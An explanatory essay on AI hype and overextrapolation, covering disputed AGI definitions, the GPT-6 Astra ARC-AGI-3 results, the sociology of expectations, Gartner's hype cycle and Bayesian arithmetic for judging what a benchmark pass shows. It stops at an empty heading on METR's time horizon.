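# Hype, public competitions and overextrapolation in expectations of AI progress

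## What hype, extrapolation and an AI winter are

Hype about artificial intelligence (AI) is publicity that overstates the technology relative to the evidence available at the time. Since the 1950s, researchers, companies and newspapers have repeatedly taken a demonstration, a contest or a product launch as a sign that machines with a human breadth of ability were near, often going further than the facts allowed. Recent forecasters have also expected too little, so past failed promises alone are not enough to judge what the next announcement means.

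For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched a model named GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% on the test under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telling reporters that people looking back might date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to "about this time". OpenAI's launch materials contain no such formal claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. What could a careful person have concluded from the result about this model, about machine intelligence generally, or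 about the next few years?

### Benchmarks and general intelligence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score or users' votes. A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test. Astra's two scores came from different harnesses. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates one system from another.

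AGI roughly means AI with human breadth of ability, but people disagree about the exact definition. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. A system that could do most office work after training on vast records of it, but learned a new card game far more slowly than a child, would meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's.

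The researchers interviewed for Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) disagree even more widely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text), because people could give them an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, thinks today's machines do not qualify, since a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. The two could agree on everything Astra does and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, so a claim that AGI has arrived cannot be right or wrong until the speaker defines the term. When Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang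 declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).

### Strict and loose meanings of hype

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype strictly, as any claim about performance, story about capabilities or description of a system that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support means properly designed, reproducible research whose result holds outside the original experiment and which the researcher describes precisely. For example, a researcher whose model does well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, may report the model's accuracy but may not claim that the model understands language. Theoretical support means a derivation from statistics or mathematics.

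This definition works well for claims about existing systems, because anyone can ask to see the experiment, but it doesn't suit forecasts. No experiment run today can show what will happen in 2030, and no theorem gives the date of an invention. Applied strictly, the definition would put a cautious forecast with stated uncertainty in the same category as a sales slogan.

In *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, the philosopher Intemann (2020) argues that hype exaggerates benefits, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides risks or invites inferences that the evidence so far does not warrant. Going beyond the evidence is not itself a fault, because scientific reasoning always does so, and investors and policymakers need predictions. Hype can mislead without containing a false sentence. One of Intemann's cases is a newspaper story about a stem-cell treatment for stroke. The article said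 openly that the trial had eighteen patients and tested only safety, but its headline and tone would lead a lay reader to think that the treatment worked. Coverage of Astra misled in a similar way. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model. Both figures were accurate, but the comparison was misleading because they came from different harnesses.

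Other writers use the word more loosely, and they differ over what makes a thing hype:

- For Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), it is the aggrandizement of something that you supposedly must buy or invest in early, lest you miss out. The pressure to buy is central here, and a well-tested product can come with that pressure too.
- The essay *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* offers a definition by outcome: a promise that an AI tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. On this reading nobody can identify hype about the future until the future arrives.
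- The website Clearer Thinking uses the word for how much people desire a thing, talk about it or find it exciting. Excitement in that sense may be entirely deserved.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) describes "deep hype", a kind of hype specific to very long-term promises. It projects a transformation of civilisation into a future so vague that hardly anyone can check the promise in the present, which sustains attention and investment for longer than an ordinary product launch could. The point about checking is good, though a promise that nobody can check today may still come true.

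The most useful definition combines Thais's appeal to evidence with Intemann's allowance for reasonable inference beyond it. By this definition, a claim is hype if it goes beyond what the evidence at the time supports, even if the speaker is sincere or the claim later proves true. Intemann calls the same fault in the pessimistic direction alarmism, the exaggeration of risks and uncertainties.

An AI winter is a period of sharply reduced funding for AI, and interest in it, that follows disappointed expectations. AI researchers began using the term in 1984, by analogy with nuclear winter. They feared a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers would spread to the press and then to funders, until serious research stopped. Historians usually count two winters, one in the 1970s and one from the late 1980s, and *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) repeats the common view that hype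 helped cause them. The consulting firm Gartner's hype cycle is a general model of a similar pattern, in which expectations peak, collapse and then slowly recover; *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) dates it to 1995. A winter does not show that the earlier forecasts were unreasonable, because funders can lose patience with sound research and can go on paying for unsound research for years.

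### Three inferences that people run together

Extrapolation means inferring a future or broader capability from a past trend or a narrower result. Overextrapolation means inferring more than the evidence supports, and underextrapolation means inferring less. A single sentence about AI often contains three separate extrapolations, each of which needs its own evidence.

The first extrapolation is from a score on particular questions to an ability that should show up on other questions as well. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Thais cites a test of reasoning about arguments that clearly lacked it. BERT, an early language model, performed well on the test, but researchers traced its performance to accidental statistical cues in the wording. Scores can also understate an ability. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How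 enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did about three times as well once the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that finding, but a low score for any developer's model may reflect the conditions of the test.

A system can be very good at one task without having general ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but nobody expects it to write letters. Musser uses this example to distinguish how good a system is from how many things it is good at. Whether strength in one area carries over to others depends on the area and on how the system works. Agüera y Arcas argues that language is special because predicting text well requires extensive knowledge about the world and makes other tasks possible. Musser notes that human brains work differently,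 since people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. If Agüera y Arcas is right about language models, success with language is better evidence of broad ability in a machine than in a person. ARC Prize notes that its own test is limited because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

Another inference goes from a past trend to a date. Suppose the best score on some benchmark rises from 20% to 40% to 60% in three successive years. A straight line through those points reaches 100% two years later. An S-shaped (logistic) curve that levels off at 80% passes through the same three points exactly but never reaches 100%. A forecaster therefore needs some reason beyond the past scores to think that whatever drove the rise will continue. Even the straight line gives only a date for a high score on that benchmark, and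 the forecaster has to make the other two inferences to get a date for AGI.

People can easily underestimate the error that comes from treating these steps as one. If someone thinks each of the three steps is 80% likely to hold, given the ones before, the probability that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If a step is weak, the benchmark is poor evidence for the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true, since general AI might arrive by a route that has nothing to do with the benchmark.

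### When a forecast is unjustified

Whether a forecast was justified depends on what the forecaster could have known at the time, not on whether it came true.

Huang said of self-driving cars in 2017 that "we can realize this vision right now", and Thais lists the remark among claims that ran ahead of what the technology could do. Even if driverless cars become common, he lacked the evidence for that claim when he made it. ARC Prize's staff made the opposite mistake. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, they hypothesised that machines would go on needing more moves than people, even in games that the machines could solve. Astra, running in the more generous of its two harnesses, used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels. The prediction was wrong but hardly badly reasoned, because ARC Prize had presented it as a hypothesis and counted moves in a way that could refute it.

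A single outcome is little evidence of how good a forecaster is. Someone who gives a 70% probability to each of many events should expect about three in ten not to happen, and if they all happened, the forecasts were too low.

Intemann argues, however, that how much evidence is enough depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. In the late 1990s the biologist Patricia Hunt warned about BPA, a chemical in plastic baby bottles, based on limited experiments with mice. Industry representatives called her alarmist, but Intemann thinks the warning may have been reasonable, given the possible harm to infants. High stakes can justify acting on a small probability and warning the public about it, but they do not make the probability larger. "This might happen within five years, and we should prepare" requires less evidence than "this will happen within five years", and a critic who treats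 the first as the second is exaggerating the original claim.

### The AI effect

Sceptics are prone to their own error, known as the AI effect. Once a machine can do something, people tend to stop counting it as intelligence. Chess was a standard mark of intellect until computers played it well, after which many observers called it mere calculation. The same happened with reading printed text and recognising speech. A well-known quip defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. Someone who reasons like this will never see progress, because they discount each success once it happens.

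Yet some of these revisions are right. If a program wins at chess by searching millions of positions, observers learn that chess does not require the general intelligence they had associated with it. They are correcting a bad inference from a score to an ability, and some philosophers defend the reclassification on roughly these grounds. The difference between a correction and an evasion is mostly timing. ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not be proof of AGI, so in September 2026 it could decline to call Astra AGI without changing its criteria. A critic who had called ARC-AGI-3 the decisive test, and withdrew that claim the day after the result, would have a much weaker defence.

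Musser observes that the field used to redraw the line between humans and machines after every advance to keep them apart, and that the leading AI companies are now trying to erase it. A company that defines AGI only after seeing what its model can do has the same problem as a sceptic who abandons a test after a machine passes it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Historical cases can suggest how a modest result turned into a large expectation, including who made the claims, who repeated them and which details they left out. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because people remember spectacular failures better than dull forecasts that came true. A benchmark audit, which checks for faulty questions, leaked answers and unequal test conditions, can show that a score is unreliable, but not that the system is weak. Researchers need experiments in which they control what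 participants see to find out what people infer from an AI's success. Even then, beliefs recorded in a laboratory may change when people face real deadlines or have real money at stake. Observing newspapers, markets and legislatures provides some evidence of how people respond outside the laboratory, though many things besides one announcement can move a share price.

Scored forecasts measure how accurate expectations are. People state in advance what they expect, preferably with probabilities, and someone later compares their answers with what happened. This requires many forecasts and questions with clear answers. Questions about benchmark scores often resolve within a year or two, but questions about AGI may stay open for decades, and their answers will depend on how each question's author defined AGI.

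## Theories of why publicity raises expectations

Investors, governments and researchers have to decide whether to act on a promise about AI long before anyone can tell whether it was right. Sociologists have studied how they decide and how their decisions then affect the technology. The journal editorial *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced this line of research. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes the approach as looking at the future instead of into it. Researchers study how people use predictions to raise money and coordinate their work, rather than trying to forecast which technologies will succeed.

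### From a promise to a requirement

The central idea, which the sociologist Harro van Lente argued in *Promising technology* (1993), is that promises turn into requirements. Someone says that a technology could do something. If enough people believe it, they begin to treat it as something the technology ought to do, and a company or country that isn't working on it has to explain why. One of his cases was the worldwide race to build high-definition television. In a later book chapter, *Forceful Futures* (2000), he wrote that a promise can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions".

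Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, describe the process as a cycle that starts with a vague promise. People derive more specific requirements from the promise. These requirements justify a protected space, where funders pay for projects and researchers can work for a time without having to show a useful product. The results can then support a new promise.

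The events that Belsunces Gonçalves lists from OpenAI's history fit these steps fairly well. In 2018 the company declared that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is a very vague promise. Its 2020 paper on scaling laws reported that larger language models perform better, which made the promise more specific by giving developers an obvious next thing to try. OpenAI also had a protected space, since it began as a nonprofit and revenue was not an early priority. Large investments followed. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership in January 2023, and in April 2025 a group led by SoftBank committed up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round of any private technology start-up.

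By then the promise had become a requirement for other people. Military and policy analysts, including some at the RAND Corporation, compared AGI to nuclear technology and warned of an arms race between the United States and China. Backers of Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project endorsed by President Trump, said it was needed to stay competitive. For developers, the requirement is a benchmark score to beat. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how laboratories that beat the previous best score receive praise, downloads, citations and public trust, so developers design their systems to compete on those tests.

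A promise of AI progress can be partly self-fulfilling. People who expect larger models to be better pay for them, and if the models are better, the next round of investors has more reason to expect the same. If a trend in AI scores depends on rising investment, anyone who extrapolates it is also assuming that investors will keep believing in larger models.

Funding cannot produce a result that is technically out of reach, however. Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, or transplanting animal organs and tissues into people, through interviews, focus groups and documents going back two decades or more. Its promoters had also attracted money and talent, but interviewees remembered much higher hopes than they now held. Patients' bodies might reject the organs, and animal diseases might spread to the patients.

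Most of the evidence for this theory comes from case studies like these, and researchers tend to choose technologies that attracted a lot of attention. The cases show that promises can become requirements, but not how often, since few people study the promises that nobody funded. They also don't show how much of OpenAI's progress came from the publicity rather than from having a method that worked.

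### The certainty trough

The people who spread a promise usually know less about its weaknesses than the people who made the discovery. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described this pattern in a 1990 book on the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. Brown and Michael explain his idea as a graph, with distance from the research along the bottom and uncertainty up the side. Uncertainty is high among the researchers, who have seen how much can go wrong in a laboratory. It is also high among distant outsiders who object to the technology or prefer a rival one. It is low among the users of the knowledge, who are in between and take the finding as settled. MacKenzie called this dip in the graph the certainty trough.

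An engineer who runs an AI benchmark may know that the score jumped when a colleague changed the test harness. The salesperson who puts the score on a slide and the minister who reads the slide see only the score. A critic who distrusts the company may doubt the score without knowing about the change.

However, some of the most confident statements about AI come from people who run laboratories. Brown and Michael saw the same thing in biotechnology. They explain that a scientist is both a researcher and an entrepreneur, and as an entrepreneur uses the research findings to attract investment. The scientist can switch between caution and confidence without feeling any contradiction. Little restrains the entrepreneur, who benefits immediately from a rising share price, while investors, patients and public bodies are usually the ones harmed if the technology fails years later.

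Brown and Michael also found that people learn unevenly from disappointment. Everyone had become less certain about xenotransplantation. Those closest to biotechnology research extended that uncertainty to stem cells, which were then the newer hope. Potential users further from the laboratory were more likely to see stem cells as a promising technology, unlike the older, failing one.

They call their fieldwork a "small snapshot". Their theory is also hard to refute because it gives insiders two roles, so a cautious insider fits it as a researcher and a confident one as an entrepreneur. A better test would compare what the same people say about the same result in an internal memo and in a presentation to investors. The people who are most aware of uncertainty also do not necessarily make the best forecasts. ARC Prize's staff knew their own test well and were still wrong about how many moves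 machines would need.

### Who gains from a strong claim

Parties other than laboratories also have a reason to exaggerate. The table lists what each party can gain from a strong claim about AI and what would make an exaggeration harder to sustain.

| Who makes the claim | What they can gain | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Investment, customers, staff, influence over regulation | Tests by an evaluator whom the laboratory neither pays nor chooses |
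| Benchmark maker | Attention and funding for a test that seems to measure something momentous | Evidence that high scorers also do well outside the test; disclosure of who paid for it |
| Journalist | Readers | An outside specialist who sees the story before publication |
| Investor | A higher price when selling to later investors | Audited accounts; a long wait before early investors may sell |
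| Grant applicant | Money for a project | A funder who compares the results with the application |
| Critic | Readers, and a reputation for seeing through the hype | Dated predictions of what AI will still fail to do |
| Safety advocate | Donations and political attention | Stated probabilities, with the evidence that would lower them |

There is direct evidence for some of these incentives. Branford and Kraft quote an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the benchmark results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". They also recount that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and that the two agreed to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI had announced its o3 model. Journalists find scores convenient because they fit in a headline, as when Forbes reported in 2023 that GPT-4 beat 90% of the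 lawyers trying to pass the bar. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that venture capitalists explicitly encourage founders to overpromise.

Critics have interests too. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that AGI is a vague term that helps executives raise money and avoid accountability, and it recommends Hanna and Bender's own book. The first conference on hype studies took place in September 2025 at the Open University of Catalonia, where Belsunces Gonçalves works, and researchers in a field devoted to hype have some reason to find plenty of it. These interests don't make the critics wrong. Everyone in the table has a financial interest, and that alone is not enough to dismiss their claims.

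One person may also fit several rows. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned US senators about the dangers of AGI in May 2023. Another of his ventures, Worldcoin, offers an identity and financial system for a world with advanced AI. He therefore stood to gain if people took either the benefits or the dangers seriously.

### Deep hype and the myth of human-like machines

Incentives explain why people make strong claims, but not why the claims about AGI have lasted so long. Belsunces Gonçalves attributes the persistence of this deep hype to nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern the technology: what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

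Uncertainty about what AGI will do and when it will arrive lets its promoters revise their promises. If AGI doesn't transform medicine, they can point to energy or education, and if it doesn't arrive by one date, they can choose another. The makers of a drug for a single disease have little else to offer if it fails. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Altman's remark of September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean eight years or fifteen. In his account, warnings of catastrophe also raise expectations, because they too present AGI as close and enormously powerful. He calls such visions sociotechnical fictions, meaning imagined futures that people take for technical knowledge because engineers and scientists present them.

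The account has three weaknesses. First, Belsunces Gonçalves assumes much of what he needs to show. He calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", yet he also describes its feasibility as controversial. Second, it is hard to think of a statement about AGI that would count against deep hype, since optimism, alarm, early dates and late dates all count as evidence for it. Third, some of the promises he quotes are easier to check than he suggests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030". Readers can check this in 2031 if Hassabis has said what he means by AGI.

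Branford and Kraft make a related argument about benchmarks. Models soon master an established benchmark, so researchers build harder ones, some meant to reveal human-like abilities. Laboratories advertise their scores on these tests, and journalists repeat them. Branford and Kraft argue that the public then comes to believe that machines are becoming more human-like, and that users and policymakers conclude that AI is too difficult for them to help shape. They also find it plausible that AI is oversold for economic and political reasons, since the people who promote this picture profit from it.

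Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models in which a little under half came with no reported evidence that they measured the intended ability. An unvalidated benchmark may still measure that ability well. They also make the stronger claim that many prominent benchmarks do nothing except mislead the public and exclude outsiders, but they cite no experiment on what the public infers from scores. Their main example is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, whose makers claim that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions". That is a narrower claim than one of human-like intelligence.

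### Sincere belief as an alternative

A simpler explanation of the same statements is that AI systems have improved a great deal, and the people who build them have noticed and are saying what they think. Someone who honestly expected AGI within ten years would raise as much money as possible, warn the government and urge others to hurry or to stop, but a cynic who wanted money and influence would do much the same. Branford and Kraft themselves assume that many, if not most, developers and researchers sincerely want better benchmarks.

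Shane Legg's forecast shows how hard it is to separate sincere belief from commercial interest. In 2011, Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. The recent investment boom cannot have been his motive, because he said this more than a decade before Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI. But he had just co-founded DeepMind, a company that meant to build AGI.

The public can also hear an exaggerated view even when everyone is sincere. Suppose that ten researchers give honest probabilities for AGI within ten years, and that their average is 30%. The two most confident, at 70% and 80%, leave to start companies, and investors who share their confidence fund them. A journalist who interviews the founders will hear an average of 75%, because investors and journalists have between them selected the most optimistic people.

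Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish these explanations. If laboratory leaders exaggerate on purpose, their private messages should be more cautious than their speeches, and court cases sometimes make such messages public. Belsunces Gonçalves says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but he doesn't measure this. A researcher could test it by collecting every dated forecast by the same person and checking whether the predicted dates move closer before funding rounds or after technical results. Sincere forecasters should push their dates back after a failure. If selection is the cause, company founders should have been more optimistic than their colleagues before they had anything to sell.

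It is most useful to compare the founders' forecasts with those of people who have the same information and no stake in the answer. If both groups give similar dates, financial interest is probably not what makes the founders optimistic. Such people are hard to find, because most people who know what happens inside a leading laboratory work there or own shares in it.

### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known theory of what happens to inflated expectations is Gartner's hype cycle. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the firm, drew the curve for a single report. Clients liked it, and the company turned it into an annual series. The curve has five phases:

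1. **Technology trigger.** An early demonstration attracts the press, often before there is a usable product.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** Reporters publicise a few successes, and some companies rush in.
3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Projects fail to deliver, interest falls and some suppliers close.
4. **Slope of enlightenment.** Users work out what the technology is good for, and better versions appear.
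5. **Plateau of productivity.** Mainstream companies adopt it.

Gartner presents the curve as a guide to action. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) call the charts a scorecard for separating hype from reality. Gartner also tells clients that its method shows how a technology "will evolve over time", which is a forecast, so researchers can check how often it comes true.

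Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, trace Gartner's hype cycle to two ideas. The first is that expectations rise and then fall, and the second is that technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, and then levelling off. Adding the two produces the hype cycle's peak, trough and recovery only if the timing is right. If the technology improves before the excitement fades, there may be no trough. If it never works well, expectations collapse and do not recover.

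Steinert and Leifer then combined Gartner's charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009 to examine them over time. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies between the reports and the model. It covers the same sector and years as Steinert and Leifer's study and shares an author with it, so the two amount to roughly one test. In a 2016 article, Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts since 2000 and found that few technologies passed through an identifiable cycle, and that Gartner had failed to spot most of the period's important technologies early in their adoption.

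In August 2024, The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth followed the pattern from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Many others spread without a slump. Of the technologies that did slump, it estimated that six in ten never recovered. On those figures, a company that buys into a technology during its slump, expecting a recovery, would be wrong more often than right.

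Defenders of the hype cycle can often explain a technology's failure to recover by saying that it hasn't finished the cycle yet. The curve's time axis has no fixed scale, so a two-year slump and a thirty-year slump both count as troughs. Gartner does give a rough estimate of how many years each technology on its charts will take to reach the plateau, and anyone can check those estimates, but the general claim that recovery follows disappointment has no deadline.

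Defenders of the curve have even more freedom in choosing what to plot. AI as a whole has had two winters and at least three periods of excitement, which is too many for one curve, but they can split it into separate curves for expert systems, neural networks and language models. A different split would give different peaks. Brown and Michael point out a related circularity in the usual story of early optimism followed by disappointment. People take high expectations as a sign that a technology is young, and then cite its youth to explain why expectations are high.

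Even if a technology followed the curve perfectly, an observer might learn little from that about its quality. *Modeling Hype* (2026) linked expectations, media attention, adoption and technical progress in a computer simulation, and expectations overshot in its preliminary runs. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argued in the same year that social dynamics alone can generate the whole curve, including the recovery, whatever the state of the technology. If they are right, newspapers could lose interest in AI and later regain it while the systems improved at a steady rate.

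To be testable, the hype cycle would need to specify a measure and a deadline. For example, Gartner could predict that press mentions of AI agents will fall by half within three years of their peak and regain half of that loss within the next five years. If it made a hundred such predictions about technologies chosen in advance, the results would show whether predictions based on the hype cycle are more accurate than guesses based on how often past technologies recovered.

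## What a test result can and cannot say about future AI

Even someone who ignores the publicity and looks only at a test result can conclude too much from it. AI researchers and their critics have argued about this since the 1960s, and a little arithmetic makes their arguments easier to apply.

### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the phrase "first-step fallacy" for treating success on a simple case as the first step on a continuous path to the general one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, adopted the phrase. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his complaint that researchers thought they were "inching along a continuum" with AI at its end, so that any improvement to a program counted as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress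 towards landing on the moon.

A monkey climbing a tree does get closer to the moon, and you could plot its height as a rising line. But climbing stops working at the top of the tree, and a moon landing needs a different method from the start. Before calling a result a first step, a person should have some idea of what the later steps are and why the same method would work for them. According to Mitchell, people applied this label, or a similar one, to the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

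GPT-3 has so far deserved to be called a first step more than Deep Blue has. Developers built far more capable systems by enlarging and further training language models of the same kind, whereas searching through chess positions led to little outside games. The first-step fallacy is a reason to ask for an argument about the later steps, but it can't show that no later steps exist. A critic who cannot think of a method may wrongly conclude that there isn't one. After Dreyfus attacked AI research in a 1965 report, Papert (1968) accused him of a "budget of fallacies" in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*.

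### Names that assume the answer

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained about researchers who name parts of a program after the abilities they hope it has. If a programmer calls the main loop "UNDERSTAND", readers will assume that the program understands something, and the programmer may come to believe it too. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, McDermott recommends calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

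*Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* also ridicules other habits, and McDermott admits to all of them. Ireson-Paine, who summarized the paper, particularly enjoyed the imaginary researcher who treats finding the faults in version one of a program as equal to having written version two. The same habit can mislead people reading about a product launch. Readers can learn from a list of known limitations what the developer would like to fix, but they still need evidence that the developer knows how to fix it.

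Mitchell applied McDermott's point about names to benchmarks. Three of the most cited language tests in 2021 had "question answering", "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" in their names. The best systems had outscored people, usually crowd workers recruited online, on all three, and one headline read "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". The tests covered only narrow versions of these abilities, and systems could score well on many such tests by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. If the headline had said that a system beat crowd workers on a dataset with a neutral name, such as G0034, readers would have had to ask what the dataset was.

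ARC-AGI-3 has the same problem, because its name includes "AGI", which is what people hope to find. The name works against ARC Prize's warning that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

### What is hard for people and what is hard for machines

Another fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that the tasks people find easy or hard are also easy or hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could more readily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. People don't notice how much work their brains do when they cross a crowded pavement, so they underestimate how hard it is to build a machine that can do the same. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a pioneer of modern neural networks, said that AI could probably automate, now or in the near future, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Mitchell thinks Ng vastly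 underestimated what happens in that second.

Google DeepMind researchers called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains" after their program AlphaGo beat a champion. Gary Marcus answered that charades would be much harder for a machine, since it requires acting, language and a grasp of what other people are thinking. When a person wins at Go, we can reasonably guess that they would be good at many other things, but that guess relies on experience with people.

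The same reasoning also applies to some criticism of machines. If Go was a poor measure of general intelligence because it turned out to be easy for a computer, then failure at a task every child can do is also a poor measure of how well a computer will do accountancy. Both inferences need evidence about which abilities occur together in machines.

The remaining fallacy Mitchell identifies is that intelligence is all in the brain. Most AI research has assumed that a mind could in principle work without a body. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that summarises a talk by Mitchell, objects that the brain may be hard to understand apart from its body and surroundings, though nobody is proposing a mysterious extra ingredient. It would be hasty to dismiss the body and surroundings as quirks of human design, or to assume that every intelligent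 system needs them. Language models have become much better at programming since 2021 without having bodies, so this is the least useful of the four fallacies for judging a forecast about office work.

Mitchell also predicted in 2021 that the cycle of AI springs and winters would probably continue. Five years later, The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips. A winter may still come. The fallacies explain why some confident forecasts had poor support, but they don't provide a more accurate date.

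### How much a passed test should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a test result should change an estimate. Suppose someone gives a new system a 10% chance of having general ability. A general system would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and a narrow system would pass it 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 are general, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are narrow, and 180 of those pass. General systems account for 90 of the 270 passes, so a pass should raise the probability from 10% to 33%.

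Now suppose that developers have tuned their narrow systems to this test, so that 80% of them pass. Out of 900 narrow systems, 720 pass, and the probability after a pass is 90/810, or 11%. The score is the same, as is the chance that a general system would achieve it, but the result is now almost worthless. In general, with G for a general system and N for a narrow one:

P(G | pass) = P(pass | G) × P(G) ÷ [P(pass | G) × P(G) + P(pass | N) × P(N)]

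The value of a result depends on how else someone could have got it. A developer can train a system on similar questions, or make many attempts and report the best. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs containing people from photographs without them. The pigeons could sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody took this as a sign of flexible reasoning.

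Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that even good scores on many benchmarks are not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. Whether they are right depends on how closely the benchmarks are related. In the first example, passing a second test of the same difficulty would raise the probability from 33% to 69%, and passing a third would raise it to 91%, if a narrow system's chances on each test were independent. If one training trick is enough to pass all three, the probability stays at 33%. Three exams with multiple-choice questions from the same textbooks are closer to the second case.

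A better test includes questions that a narrow system would get wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups' final ratings often agreed, but when evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently. A test using only well-known newspapers would not have shown this difference.

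Failing is also evidence. In the first example, 10 general systems and 720 narrow ones fail, so a failure cuts the probability that a system is general from 10% to about 1.4%. If a bad harness makes general systems fail 40% of the time, a failure cuts that probability only to about 5%.

Bayes' rule doesn't determine the starting probability. After the same pass on the untuned test, someone who began at 1% should be at about 4%, and someone who began at 50% should be at about 82%. Both may have read the result correctly. The calculation also leaves out systems between narrow and general, and it concerns a system that exists today. A forecast about later systems needs a trend, which can mislead in a different way.

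### Why early growth doesn't reveal a ceiling

A logistic curve starts out looking almost exactly like an exponential curve, which grows by the same percentage in every period and never levels off. If C is the logistic curve's ceiling, r the growth rate and a a constant that sets the starting point, the two curves are:

Logistic: C ÷ (1 + a·e^(−rt))

Exponential: (C ÷ a)·e^(rt)

Dividing the logistic curve by the exponential gives 1 minus the fraction of the ceiling that the logistic curve has reached. The logistic curve is therefore 1% below the exponential when it reaches one hundredth of the ceiling, 10% below at one tenth, and 50% below at half.

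Someone who can measure an ability only to within 20% would therefore be unable to tell logistic from exponential growth when the ability had already reached a tenth of its ceiling. The two curves can also separate quickly after that. While the logistic curve rises from a tenth of its ceiling to half, the exponential grows ninefold, or a little over three doublings. If the exponential doubles every three months, the gap between the curves would grow from 10% to 50% in less than ten months.

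None of this is evidence of a low ceiling on AI progress. Early data are consistent both with a ceiling just above today's level and with one a thousand times higher, and small differences in the data change the estimate greatly. Any reason to expect a low ceiling has to come from other evidence, such as a shortage of chips, money or training data.

### METR's time horizon

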